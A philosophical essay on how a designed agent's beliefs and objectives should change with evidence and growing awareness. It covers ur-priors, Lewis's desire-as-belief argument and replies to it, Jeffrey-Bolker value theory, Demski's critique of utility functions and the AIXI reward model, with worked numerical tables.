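Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) that rational agents need not keep the old probability ratios. In one example, someone sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would work late. He concludes that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for his birthday, a possibility that had not occurred to him. It now seems reasonable for him to think an affair less likely, relative to their being only friends, than he did before.

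Whether this is a counterexample depends on how we describe the discovery. Suppose he had credence 0.60 that they were having an affair and 0.40 that they were only friends.

| | Before | Party added as a new possibility | Party treated as part of "only friends" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affair | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Only friends, ordinary visit | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Only friends, planning a party | not considered | 0.50 | 0.24 |

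In the middle column, the old "only friends" meant an ordinary visit. His credences in an affair and an ordinary visit stay in the ratio 3 to 2, and his credence in an affair still falls to 0.30. In the last column, "only friends" included party planning all along, although he had never thought of it. Keeping the 3 to 2 ratio between an affair and "only friends" then leaves his credence in an affair at 0.60, however likely he thinks a party is. A defender of the rule can choose the middle description because it gives the sensible answer, but the rule doesn't determine which description is right.

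That depends on what "They are only friends" meant to him before he had thought of parties, and he may not have had a settled meaning in mind. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that when an agent's awareness grows, the boundary between its old and new commitments is blurred, so there is no general rule for changing as little as possible.

One could also reply that the man got new evidence, since the friend's suggestion is a sign that a party is plausible. He could first give the party some probability by reducing his other probabilities in proportion, and then conditionalize on the suggestion. This explains the example as told, but his confidence would have changed in the same way if he had thought of the party himself.

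A better explanation is that his odds of 3 to 2 already reflected what he saw at the door. Before that evening he presumably thought an affair very unlikely, and the visit changed his mind because he could think of hardly any innocent reason for it. Now that he can think of one, he should reconsider how strongly the visit supported an affair. To do this, he needs some record of what he would believe without that evidence.

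### A prior that never changes

Some Bayesians give agents such a record, which Meacham calls an ur-prior. It is a probability function that encodes how the agent should respond to any body of evidence. Instead of updating yesterday's credences, the agent works out today's from the ur-prior and its current evidence:

P_now(S) = P_ur(S | E_now).

The cat-protecting agent, which could not stop being certain of a false alarm, would benefit from this. If its current evidence is that the detector was silent, the ur-prior returns its credence that there is an animal to 0.99, whatever it believed in the meantime. Meacham lists similar advantages for agents that have forgotten evidence or made a mistake in an earlier update.

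An ur-prior also seems like something a designer could fix permanently. Evidence enters the formula only as E_now, so it changes the agent's credences but never the function that produces them. The designer would settle in advance how the agent responds to every body of evidence it can represent.

Whether such an agent could come to believe in relativity depends on what an ur-prior is. Meacham distinguishes three accounts:

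- The ur-prior is the agent's initial credences.
- It is any function that yields the agent's credences at every time when combined with its evidence at that time.
- It represents the agent's evidential standards, meaning roughly what the agent now finds plausible before considering any evidence.

On the first two accounts, an agent that starts without the hypothesis of relativity generally never acquires it, although Meacham allows an exception if a further norm requires some initial credence in it. Evidential standards can accommodate it more easily because they can change over time, but a designer who wants a prior that never changes cannot use that solution.

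### Resetting the prior

If the designer allows the prior to change, the agent could reset its prior to include the new theory and then update on all its old evidence again. This also helps with what Bayesians call the problem of old evidence. Physicists had known about Mercury's orbit for decades before 1915, so their credence in it was already 1, and conditionalizing on it could not support general relativity. Yet Einstein regarded his explanation of the orbit as powerful support for the theory.

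The table below shows how the astronomer could reset his prior. Unseen matter and Hall's law could each have produced many rates of rotation, depending on the amount of matter or the exact exponent, so neither made the observed rate very probable. Relativity predicted the observed rate, so the table rounds the probability of that rate under relativity to 1.

| | Old prior | New prior | Probability of Mercury's observed motion | Credence after absorbing it |
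|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen matter | 0.75 | 0.741 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Hall's law | 0.25 | 0.247 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Relativity | none | 0.012 | 1 | 0.20 |

With these figures, the astronomer's credence of 0.20 in relativity comes from a very low prior and a strong prediction. Reverse Bayesianism gave the same three credences but did not explain the 0.20. This method partly explains it, but someone still has to choose the 0.012.

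The astronomer also chooses this number when he already knows the evidence. If he wanted a credence of 0.90 in relativity, he could get it by starting at 0.31. Meacham acknowledges that the account based on evidential standards doesn't specify how those standards should change. He suggests that perhaps no further norms apply, or that they do but still have to be worked out. If no further norms apply, an agent can reach almost any conclusion that its evidence doesn't contradict.

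Among the objections to his test for conceptual change, Chalmers lists in *Constructing the World, Chapter 7* that people can reset their priors and that they sometimes lack the conditional credences the test needs. The astronomer illustrates both. He had no earlier conditional credences in relativity, so the test cannot be applied to it. His credence in unseen matter fell from 0.60 to 0.48 without any new observations of Mercury. The principle CS implies that he was either irrational or changed what he meant by "unseen matter", but it seems more natural to say that he heard of a better theory.

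Chalmers's principle applies only to fully rational agents, so he could answer that a fully rational astronomer would have considered relativity from the start. This answer protects the principle but makes the actual astronomer's 0.60 a failure of rationality, and Meacham notes that some philosophers will want an account on which the astronomer was never at fault. It also means that we cannot use the test to determine whether any real agent's concepts have changed when it learns of a new theory.

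Letting agents reset their priors without limit would be worse for the test. Fred should have lowered his credence to 0.04 when he met the tidy bachelor, but he could then adopt a new prior that supported 0.90 and claim to have been rational throughout. A narrower rule would let an agent reset its priors only to make room for a new hypothesis, and would require it to keep the ratios between its old priors, as the astronomer did. This rule would not help Fred, because he had thought of no new hypothesis.

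This restriction excludes changes that some philosophers consider rational. Meacham describes someone choosing between two theories that fit the evidence equally well, one simpler and the other more unified. She might come to value unification more, and change her credences without learning anything new. Other philosophers believe that each body of evidence permits only one rational set of credences. On that view, her credences before and after the change cannot both have been rational, because her evidence was the same. The same applies to the astronomer's credences before and after he heard of relativity.

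The philosopher Bas van Fraassen thinks such cases show that Bayesianism cannot account for far-reaching changes of view, including scientific conversions. Dormandy (2012), in *Rationality*, answers that his criticism applies only to a restrictive form of Bayesianism. On her view, any experience that gives an agent a reason for belief provides evidence, so even a conversion can be a rational response to evidence. But if the astronomer's evidence is that he now understands relativity, he can conditionalize on it only if he already had a credence in relativity given that evidence, and he did not.

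### The value of an unforeseen outcome

A discovery can also leave gaps in an agent's utility function. Suppose the cat-protecting agent still values rescuing an animal at 10 and a machine at 0, and the effort of a rescue still subtracts 3. Its credence that the creature in the cellar is an animal is 0.25, so a rescue has an expected utility of 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, and the agent stays put. Then it learns that some of the creatures are living bodies controlled by a machine in the skull. It gives this possibility a credence of 0.20 and keeps the old ratio, which leaves 0.20 for an animal and 0.60 for a machine. If u is the value of rescuing a hybrid, then

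EU(rescue) = 0.20 × 10 + 0.60 × 0 + 0.20 × u − 3 = 0.20 × u − 1.

The agent should attempt the rescue if u is above 5, but neither of its old values determines u.

Karni and Vierø's theory places no limit on this number, the value the agent gives to the new outcome. One of their axioms requires the agent to rank gambles over the old outcomes as it did before, so the values of 10 and 0 carry over (apart from an arbitrary choice of scale). In a later paper, they quote the economist Kelvin Lancaster's complaint that, in traditional theory, you can know all of a consumer's preferences among existing goods and still know nothing about her preferences once a new good appears. They point out that in their theory, at least the agent's attitudes to risk and the relative likelihoods of old events carry over.

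The axiom also rules out a change that some designers might want. The hybrids might lead the agent to conclude that the ability to feel had always mattered more than being made of flesh, and then to revalue the animals and machines it already knew about. Karni and Vierø's agent can add a value for hybrids, but it must keep its ranking of gambles over animals and machines.

Karni and Vierø (2016) model an agent that has beliefs about how likely it is to discover consequences it cannot yet describe, and assigns a utility to those consequences. This utility serves the same purpose for values as the catch-all does for beliefs. If the designers had set the value of anything unforeseen at 4, the agent would have had a number to use before anyone had heard of hybrids. If it applied that number unchanged to the creature in the cellar, the rescue would have an expected utility of −0.2, and the agent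 would leave the creature there. Once the designers knew what hybrids were, they might consider 4 far too low.

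## Utilities assigned to complete worlds

The designers had no value for rescuing a hybrid because they hadn't thought of hybrids when they chose the values for animals and machines. Suppose they could go through every complete scenario in advance and assign a utility U(w) to the world w that it describes. Complete scenarios leave nothing out, so no unforeseen outcomes would remain. This is the closest parallel to a scenario conditional, which settles what to say about cats if a certain scenario is actual. U(w) settles how good it would be for that scenario to be actual.

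The agent doesn't know which world is actual, so it still has to maximize expected utility. With worlds as the outcomes and E as its total evidence, the expected utility of an act a is

EU(a | E) = Σ P(w | a and E) × U(w), summed over all worlds w.

Decision theorists agree that one should maximize expected value, as *Supposition and Choice* notes, but they disagree about which probabilities to use as weights. The formula above belongs to evidential decision theory, which uses the agent's credence in w given that it performs the act. Causal decision theory can use the same utilities, but it weights the utility of w by the probability that w would come about if the agent performed the act, so an act gets no credit for merely being a sign of something good.

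Suppose a cat goes missing on a cold evening. It is in either the barn or the boathouse, and the agent has time to search only one. Each act can therefore lead to two kinds of world. Worlds of the same kind differ in many details, but suppose they are equally good. The agent then finds fresh tracks leading to the boathouse.

| World | U(w) | Credence given the act, before the tracks | Credence given the act, after the tracks |
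|---|---|---|---|
| Searches the barn, cat in the barn | 10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Searches the barn, cat in the boathouse | 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Searches the boathouse, cat in the barn | 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Searches the boathouse, cat in the boathouse | 10 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Before the agent sees the tracks, searching the barn has an expected utility of 7 and searching the boathouse 3. Afterwards the figures are 2 and 8, so the agent goes to the boathouse. The utilities in the second column have not changed. The agent still has utilities for the worlds without tracks, but they no longer affect its choice because it now gives those worlds credence 0. The remaining worlds already included the tracks, so the agent learns nothing new about how good those worlds are from finding the tracks. The same two cases explained why evidence could not revise the scenario conditional.

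### A number that evidence cannot reach

The scenario conditional needed a proof that no evidence could push the agent's credence in it below a certain minimum. U(w) needs no such proof, because conditionalization changes only credences. U(w) is therefore immune to evidence partly because whoever builds the model puts everything that evidence should change into P and everything else into U. If the designers assigned 10 to a world that should have received 4, nothing the agent observes will correct the mistake.

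If we assign utilities to complete worlds, we can treat some apparent changes of value as changes of belief. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, until the early twentieth century "utility" commonly meant a psychological quantity, often the degree of pleasure minus the degree of pain. Evidence can bear on utility in this sense, since a woman may discover that she enjoys opera less than she expected. But if utilities belong to complete worlds, how much she enjoys opera is one of the facts about each world, so her discovery changes her credences about which world she is in and leaves her utility function the same.

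A fixed utility function over complete worlds can fit any behaviour. Suppose an agent guards the machines until 1 March and then sells them for scrap, although it learned nothing that day. A utility function that gives high values to worlds in which the agent does exactly this fits its behaviour, so we need not conclude that its objective changed.

Whatever an agent does, it maximizes the expected value of some fixed utility function over complete worlds. Let π be any rule that prescribes an act for every course of evidence, and let U(w) be 1 if the agent follows π throughout w and 0 if it doesn't. As long as the agent has followed π so far and expects to go on doing so, the act that π prescribes has an expected utility of 1 and every other act has an expected utility of 0. So knowing that an agent's utility function never changes isn't enough to predict anything about what it will do. We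 also need some limit on which differences between worlds can affect their utility.

### How finely to describe an outcome

The statistician Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), separated the objects of belief from the objects of value. The agent has credences about states of the world and utilities for consequences, and an act assigns a consequence to each state. In his omelette example, someone has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. If she breaks it into the bowl, the consequence is a six-egg omelette if the egg is good, and no omelette and five wasted eggs if it is rotten. Sniffing the egg may change her credence that it is rotten, but it doesn't change the utility she assigns to an omelette.

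Savage called such simplified problems small worlds. They work only if the consequences include everything the person cares about. If she would be embarrassed to serve a smaller omelette to a guest who had watched her throw an egg away, then "five-egg omelette" covers two outcomes she values differently, and she must list them separately. But it is unclear when she should stop dividing outcomes.

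In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome showed what happens if an agent can always distinguish outcomes more finely. His character Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because refusing the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. These preferences form a cycle, so no utilities for the three outcomes fit them. However, Maurice can reply that staying at home after refusing the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after refusing Rome. If staying at home is worth 1 after refusing the mountains and 4 after refusing Rome, while mountaineering is worth 2 and Rome 3, all his choices maximize utility.

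If an agent can always defend circular preferences by saying that the outcomes differ, the requirement that preferences not be circular rules nothing out. Broome's solution was to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice may be such a difference, but the day of the week usually isn't. This restores the requirement, but designers who follow Broome must judge which differences could justify a preference, and so decide what is worth caring about, before they assign any utilities.

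Very detailed outcomes also cause a problem within Savage's theory. His axioms require an agent to rank every way of assigning consequences to states, including combinations that nobody could bring about. An ordinary omelette causes no difficulty, because one can imagine it whether the egg is good or rotten. But "an omelette ruined by a rotten egg" can't be the consequence in a state where the egg is good. A complete world includes its own state, so if complete worlds were the consequences, the theory would require preferences about contradictions. The theory therefore needs less detailed outcomes, and the designers have to guess which details they can safely leave out. If they write "the creature is safe" for the cat-protecting agent, they have decided that it doesn't matter whether the creature is a machine.

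### Objectives as beliefs about what is good

One might propose instead that an objective is a belief about what is good. Evidence could then revise it like any other belief, which might appeal to designers who are unsure of their own values. David Lewis argued against a precise version of this proposal in two papers, published in 1988 and 1996. He was defending a view he attributed to David Hume, that beliefs and desires are different kinds of state and that desires are what ultimately move us.

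Let V(A) measure how strongly the agent desires that A be true, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let Å ("A-halo") be the proposition that A is good. Lewis's target, which he called Desire as Belief, holds that a rational agent's desires always satisfy V(A) = P(Å). He combined it with a second principle, Invariance, according to which learning that A is true doesn't change how desirable A is. If V_A is the agent's desire after learning A, this means that V_A(A) = V(A). For an agent that conditionalizes, it follows that

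P(Å | A) = V_A(A) = V(A) = P(Å).

The first step applies Desire as Belief after the agent has learned A, the second applies Invariance, and the third applies Desire as Belief before the agent has learned A. So the agent must always treat A and Å as independent. But new evidence can easily make them dependent.

Suppose A is "The machines have been repaired", Å is "It is good for the machines to be repaired", and the two are independent at first. The agent then learns from a reliable note that at least one of them is true.

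| | Before the note | After the note |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired, and repair is good | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| Repaired, and repair is not good | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Not repaired, and repair is good | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| Not repaired, and repair is not good | 0.20 | 0 |
| Credence that repair is good | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| The same, given that the machines have been repaired | 0.60 | 0.60 |

After reading the note, the agent should desire the repair to degree 0.75. If it then learns that the repair was made, Desire as Belief requires a desire of 0.60, but Invariance requires the desire to stay at 0.75. Except in trivial cases, no agent can conditionalize and satisfy both principles.

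Lewis supported Invariance by arguing that a complete description of a world includes what is good in it, so we can value that world from the description alone and ignore our own opinions about what is good. He imagined a case in which pain is the only good and everyone is about to suffer terrible pain forever. He thought he would have to call this case good. Because he actually believed that pain is bad, he thought the case extremely improbable, but this belief did not lower the case's value.

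### Letting "good" depend on the agent

Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, noticed that Lewis uses a single proposition Å for each A, whose probability equals the desirability of A under every combination of credences and desires. They require only that each combination have some suitable proposition, which may differ between combinations. When the note arrives, "Repair is good" may come to express a different proposition, and then nothing forces the old equality to fail.

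Hájek and Pettit call this an indexical thesis, because the content of "good" varies with the speaker's state of mind, as the content of "here" varies with the speaker's location. Some accounts of moral language are indexical in this sense. G. E. Moore described a form of subjectivism on which "It is good that A" means that the speaker approves of A. Hájek and Pettit also argue that "right" is indexical if the right act is the one that maximizes expected goodness, since an agent's expectations change with its evidence.

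Lewis had anticipated the move and thought it too easy. If one may choose a new proposition for each state of mind, almost any desire will match the agent's credence in some proposition, and there is no reason to call that proposition "A is good". Hájek and Pettit answer that moral theories can restrict the choice enough to make the thesis substantial. Another objection is that if "good" means "approved of by me", two people who seem to disagree about whether A is good are only reporting different attitudes. They reply that people who assume their minds work alike may treat a difference in attitudes as a sign that one of them has gone wrong.

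This reply explains why people would go on arguing, but it doesn't help a designer who wants evidence to correct an agent's values. On the subjectivist reading, an agent that wonders whether guarding machines is good is wondering whether it approves of guarding them. It can settle this by examining its own attitudes, even if those attitudes are the designer's mistake. The account based on expected goodness is more useful because the agent can be wrong about the consequences of its acts, but the account needs a standard of goodness that it doesn't supply.

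### Separating facts from values

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, keep the meaning of "good" fixed. They describe each possible world as a pair consisting of a non-evaluative state, which might contain all the physical facts, and an evaluative state, which might contain all the facts about what is good. They then assume that the agent's credence in each world is the product of its credences in the two parts:

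P(w) = P(facts of w) × P(values of w).

On this assumption, no factual evidence changes the agent's credence in a purely evaluative proposition, so if A is purely factual and Å purely evaluative, they remain independent whatever facts the agent learns. Desire as Belief and Invariance are therefore consistent for these propositions. The construction does not cover the note in the example above, which mixed factual and evaluative content by stating that either the machines had been repaired or repairing them would be good.

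Under this assumption, an agent that is meant to learn what is good cannot treat non-evaluative facts as evidence about values. Suppose it has a credence of 0.30 that anything that purrs matters, and 0.70 that only animals do. When it learns that the creatures are machines, its credence that guarding them is good falls to 0.30. This change is appropriate, because the agent has learned which of its opinions applies. But if it then learns that a hundred careful people studied the question for ten years and all concluded that machines matter, its credence stays at 0.30, because what people have said and written is a non-evaluative fact. The construction answers Lewis but makes the agent's opinions about value as immune to factual evidence as a utility function would be.

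Bradley and List argue that there is no reason to accept Invariance when the agent sees a connection between facts and values. Their example is about how much each decathlon event should count in judging who is a good athlete. Someone who expects to do badly in the 100 metres and well in the high jump will prefer worlds in which the high jump counts for more. If she learns that she will do well in the 100 metres, her preference may reverse. So her evaluation of a world may depend on what she expects to happen, even when a complete description of that world includes what is good in it.

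They conclude that three claims are inconsistent: desires always match beliefs about what is desirable, learning that something is true never changes the desire for it, and what is true is sometimes correlated with what is desirable. Followers of Hume can give up the first claim. Those who want to learn about values from factual evidence need the third, so they must give up the second or accept a weaker connection between desire and belief.

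### From one degree of goodness to many

Byrne and Hájek argued in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997) that a defender of Desire as Belief could escape Lewis's arguments by adopting a version of causal decision theory. Williams replied in *Counterfactual desire as belief* (2010) that the arguments still work for some versions, and that the one version in which they cannot be formulated is objectionable for other reasons.

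A simpler problem affects both the evidential and causal forms. In *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, Stefánsson and Bradley (2016) imagine that two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. We are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and equally certain about saving Bob. We also think saving both would be about twice as desirable as saving one. But if our desire to save Ann equals our credence that saving her is good, it is already close to 1, and no credence can be twice that high. A credence measures how sure we are that something is good, which is different from how good it is.

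Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed a thesis that avoids this problem. Let G_i be the proposition that the world is good to degree i. Then a rational agent's desire for A should be

V(A) = Σ i × P(G_i | A).

The strength of an agent's desire for A is the goodness the agent expects if A is true. Saving both friends can now be about twice as desirable as saving one, because the agent expects about twice as much good from it. Lewis's proof does not apply either, because conditionalizing on A leaves every credence given A unchanged.

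Broome's formula is expected utility with U(w) set equal to the goodness of w. So designers can make an agent's objectives respond to evidence about value without letting that evidence change its utility function. They can include facts about goodness in the worlds, instruct the agent to prefer better worlds, and let it learn which worlds those are. An agent that learned that machines matter would start guarding them, with its utility function unchanged. But the designers would still have to supply the credences that connect evidence with goodness, and these would determine much of what a list of values would otherwise have determined.

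### Values for propositions

All these proposals assign a value to each complete world, though some let the agent be unsure what that value is. Richard Jeffrey developed a theory that assigns values to propositions and doesn't need complete worlds, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms. The value of a proposition A, written V(A), measures how much the agent would welcome the news that A is true. Stefánsson and Bradley note that Savage suggested this reading to Jeffrey. Acts need no special treatment because they are propositions that the agent can make true.

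The central axiom is about averaging. Suppose A and B cannot both be true. If the agent prefers A to B, then "A or B" must rank below A and above B, and if it is indifferent between them, "A or B" must rank equally with both. In numbers,

V(A or B) = [P(A) × V(A) + P(B) × V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

For the agent looking for the missing cat, the proposition "I search the barn" has a value of 7 before the agent sees the tracks and 2 afterwards. The value of searching and finding the cat stays at 10, and the value of searching and not finding it stays at 0. So far this is the same calculation as before, with propositions in place of worlds.

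However, "I search the barn and the cat is there" leaves open whether the cat is still alive. Suppose finding it alive is worth 11, finding it dead is worth 1, and the agent's credence that it is alive is 0.90. Then the value of 10 was itself an average, 0.90 × 11 + 0.10 × 1. If the agent learns that frost came early and its credence falls to 0.50, the value of finding the cat in the barn drops to 6. The 11 and the 1 may be averages too, since a living cat may be healthy or injured. In Bolker's version, every proposition that could be true divides into more specific ones, so there are no complete worlds whose values are final.

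Nevertheless, learning changes these values in an orderly way. If the agent conditionalizes on E and keeps its scale of value the same, then

V_E(A) = V(A and E).

When the agent learns E, the new value of A is the old value of A together with E, just as the new credence in A is the old credence given E. The designers can therefore settle in advance how the agent will respond to evidence without settling the final value of anything. To protect an objective in this theory, they have to protect the whole initial system of credences and values, because the value of each proposition depends on how probable its more specific versions are.

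Jeffrey's usual scale adds a complication by fixing the value of a tautology, such as "Either it will rain or it won't", at 0, because a tautology is never news. Suppose the agent always values the news that all the cats will survive the winter 20 units more than the news that not all of them will. The two values, weighted by their probabilities, must then average 0.

| Credence that all the cats will survive | Value of "They will all survive" | Value of "They will not all survive" |
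|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | −10 |
| 0.90 | 2 | −18 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | −19.8 |

As the agent becomes surer that the cats will survive, the news that they will has less value for it. When the agent is certain, the news has a value of 0. Stefánsson and Bradley conclude that Invariance is false in the decision theory Lewis was using, so his proof against Desire as Belief fails, although the case of Ann and Bob still refutes the simple version of that thesis.

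This diagnosis depends on the choice of scale. On Jeffrey's scale, the agent subtracts the value of E from everything after learning E, so V_E(A) = V(A and E) − V(E). Without the subtraction, the value of A after learning A is V(A and A) = V(A), and Invariance holds. *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* reports that Jeffrey and the decision theorist James Joyce accept a thesis that implies Invariance. The subtraction is the same for every option, so it never changes what the agent chooses. Stefánsson and Bradley also stress that the ranking of worlds from better to worse can stay fixed while the numbers change. So the failure of Invariance doesn't mean that the agent cares less about its cats once it is sure they are safe.

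### One set of preferences, many descriptions

So far, evidence has changed P but not U, or has changed V through P. This assumes that we can distinguish an agent's credences from its values. If we start from the agent's preferences, as Jeffrey and Bolker do, we often can't. Hájek and Pettit note that preferences determine the value function only up to a fractional linear transformation, which also changes the probabilities.

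With a tautology worth 0, we can choose a number c and replace the agent's credences and values by

P'(A) = P(A) × [1 + c × V(A)] and V'(A) = V(A) / [1 + c × V(A)],

provided that 1 + c × V(A) is always positive. The new credences obey the rules of probability, and the new values rank all propositions in the same order as the old ones. The table shows the result for c = 0.5.

| What happens this winter | P | V | P' | V' |
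|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every cat thrives | 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Most cats thrive | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Some cats fall ill | 0.25 | −0.4 | 0.20 | −0.50 |
| Every cat dies | 0.25 | −1.6 | 0.05 | −8.00 |

On the second description, the agent considers the worst outcome one fifth as likely and five times as bad. For each outcome, probability multiplied by value is the same on both descriptions, so we can't tell from the agent's preferences between propositions which description is correct. Evidence doesn't help either. If the agent learns that at least some cats will survive, its credences in the remaining outcomes are 0.33 each on the first description and 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21 on the second, but the two descriptions still agree on every preference. Preferences determine unique credences only in special cases, such as when the agent's values have no upper or lower limit.

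Savage's theory does yield a single set of credences, but only because it assumes that a given consequence is worth the same in every state. That assumption is false if an omelette is worth more to the cook when eggs are scarce. Hájek and Pettit point out that the choice of description also matters for Desire as Belief, since V(A) = P(Å) may be true on one description of an agent and false on another that fits its preferences equally well.

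This problem arises for anyone who has to infer an agent's objectives from its preferences, but not for designers who write P and U into the agent separately, because they know which numbers they wrote. Preferences over propositions won't always show an observer whether the agent cares little about the worst outcome or merely thinks it unlikely.

### Demski's case against utility functions

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, criticizes a view he calls reductive utility and recommends the Jeffrey-Bolker theory as a better model of rational agents. Reductive utility assumes that worlds are, more or less, complete physical configurations of the universe, that an agent's preferences assign a number to each world, and that this assignment is computable. This means that a program could take a description of any world and calculate its utility to any desired accuracy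 in finite time.

Under the first two assumptions, if a world is an arrangement of quarks and the agent cares about cats, its utility function must have a way to detect cats among the quarks. Demski prefers to start from what the agent can think about. In the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, the agent has beliefs and values about propositions, which can be about cats or quarks, so neither is more basic. This would also make it easier to add new concepts, but it is harder to say what happens to an objective when the agent gives up old ones.

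His main argument concerns the third assumption. In his example, an agent receives 10 units of utility if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. It may press the button on any day, and time goes on forever. We can write each world as an endless string of digits, with a 1 for the day on which the agent presses the button and a 0 for every other day. A program that computes the utility can stop as soon as it finds a 1. But in the world where the agent never presses the button, the program can never output −10, because a 1 could still follow however many zeros it has read. So this simple utility function is not computable.

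A Jeffrey-Bolker agent can treat "I never press the button" as a single proposition and give it a credence. Suppose it starts with a credence of 1/2 that it will never press the button, 1/4 that it will press it on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. After n days without a press, its credence that it will ever press the button is 1 / (1 + 2^n).

| Days without a press | Credence that it will ever press | Expected utility of its prospects |
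|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | −9.98 |

Each row takes only a short calculation, even though no program can compute the utilities of the worlds. Pressing the button now is worth 10, so the agent does so.

A defender of utilities over worlds can question whether we need non-computable utility functions. In the discussion below Demski's essay, a reviewer argued that computable utility functions are not yet well understood and that it would be better to study them first. Non-computable ones can also leave an agent without a best option. Suppose pressing the button on day n is worth 10 − 1/n, and never pressing it is worth −10. Whichever day the agent chooses, a later day would be better, so no plan is best. Demski answers that some human preferences may have this structure, and that he doesn't want a theory of rationality to rule them out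 in advance.

One could also write each world so that its first digit records whether the agent ever presses the button, which would let a program read off the utility at once. Demski replies that this notation would include a string that begins with a 1 for "pressed" but has zeros for every day, which describes no possible world.

The reviewer's strongest objection is that moving from worlds to propositions doesn't always make the calculation possible. It does in Demski's example because he chose credences that are easy to add up. Suppose instead that someone picks a computer program at random, and the button gets pressed on day n if and only if the program finishes at step n. An agent can compute the probability of any finite sequence of days. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a randomly chosen program eventually finishes, which no algorithm can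 compute. So the agent still can't calculate the value of its prospects.

For difficult cases Demski relies on logical induction, a method for assigning credences to mathematical and logical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. It requires only that nobody can too easily find bets that guarantee the agent a loss. The agent's utility estimates would have to meet the same requirement, and the agent would not need to derive them from a utility function. He concedes that when delay has some benefit, such an agent might keep believing that it will press the button tomorrow and never press it. The reviewer was not persuaded that logical induction solves the problem.

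A defender can also point out that the two kinds of model are closely related. Any credences and utilities over worlds yield values for propositions by averaging, as Demski agrees. He has heard that one can also recover utilities over worlds from values for propositions, though not by a method anyone could carry out. If so, an agent could calculate entirely with propositions and still behave as if it had a fixed utility for every complete world, even though it could never compute those utilities. Demski later acknowledged in the discussion that he had shown only that one particular view has a plausibly more useful alternative, and had not made a good case against utility functions in general.

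Demski's argument is more convincing as an account of how a limited agent could represent what it cares about. No real agent could list the utilities of all complete worlds, and an agent that uses Savage's small worlds will sometimes discover that it left out something important. It then needs to add detail without contradicting its earlier estimates. The averaging formula allows this, because the value of "five-egg omelette" must equal the weighted average of the values of its more specific versions. Demski also doubts that there is ever a most specific version, since one can always add another fact. He would treat "There is nothing else" as one more claim about the world, like the "that's all" clause in Chalmers's description of the actual world.

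How well the agent's objectives are protected then depends on how it updates. If a Jeffrey-Bolker agent conditionalizes, its initial credences and values determine how it will value everything given any evidence it can represent, so its objectives are as fixed as they would be with utilities over worlds. But Demski favours a looser arrangement, in which the agent receives many kinds of feedback, including abstract judgements about what is valuable, and adjusts its estimates to make them as coherent as it can. Feedback could then lead the agent to lower the value it assigns to guarding machines even if it had learned nothing new about the machines. A defender of fixed utilities could redescribe this as learning which worlds are good, as Broome's formula allows. But the defender would then have to say how probable each piece of feedback was given each hypothesis about which worlds are good,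 and an agent that only tries to keep its estimates coherent may never have had such credences.

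## Objectives stated in rewards and sensor readings

Designers can avoid describing worlds by stating the objective in terms of the agent's own inputs. An artificial agent receives a series of percepts, such as camera images or readings from a metal detector. In reinforcement learning, each percept also contains a reward, a number that the designers try to make high when the agent does what they want. The agent tries to maximize its total reward. The designers of the cat-protecting agent would not need to define "cat". They would send high numbers while the cats were safe and let the agent learn what produces them.

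### AIXI

The standard theoretical model of such an agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It acts and receives percepts in numbered cycles. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives its rule for choosing an action in one line, which we can split into two:

a_k = argmax_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} (r_k + … + r_m) × W,

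where W = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over every program q that outputs o_1 r_1 … o_m r_m when given the actions a_1 … a_m.

- k is the present cycle and m is the last cycle of the agent's life.
- a_k is the action in cycle k, o_k is the observation that follows it, and r_k is the reward that comes with the observation.
- q is a computer program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs percepts. Each program is one hypothesis about the environment.
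- ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so simple hypotheses start with more credence.
- W is the total weight of the programs that fit a given history of actions and percepts.
- Each Σ adds up the results for all the percepts that might come next, each max takes the best action at that point, and argmax picks the present action with the highest total.

The sums and maxima alternate because the agent will see each percept before it chooses its next action.

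Suppose the agent is in its last cycle and only two programs fit its history, one 10 bits long and the other 12. (Realistic programs would be far longer.) Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so the agent's credences in them are 0.80 and 0.20. Under the shorter program, offering the creatures food brings a reward of 1 and offering machine oil brings 0. Under the longer program, the rewards are reversed. The agent expects a reward of 0.80 from food and 0.20 from oil, so it offers food. If there were another cycle, a reward of 0 for the food would eliminate the shorter program, and the agent would switch to oil.

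No computer could run AIXI exactly, because no algorithm can find all the programs that fit a history. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats it as the theoretical upper bound on intelligence, measured as an agent's average reward across all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones.

### A value under every hypothesis

The hybrid creature in the cellar caused trouble because nobody had given it a value. AIXI cannot run into this problem, because every hypothesis it considers is a program that outputs strings of percepts, and the sum r_k + … + r_m has a value for every such string. Whether the creatures are animals, robots from Mars, or half animal and half machine, some program predicts the rewards for feeding them, so the agent never has to decide whether any of them are cats.

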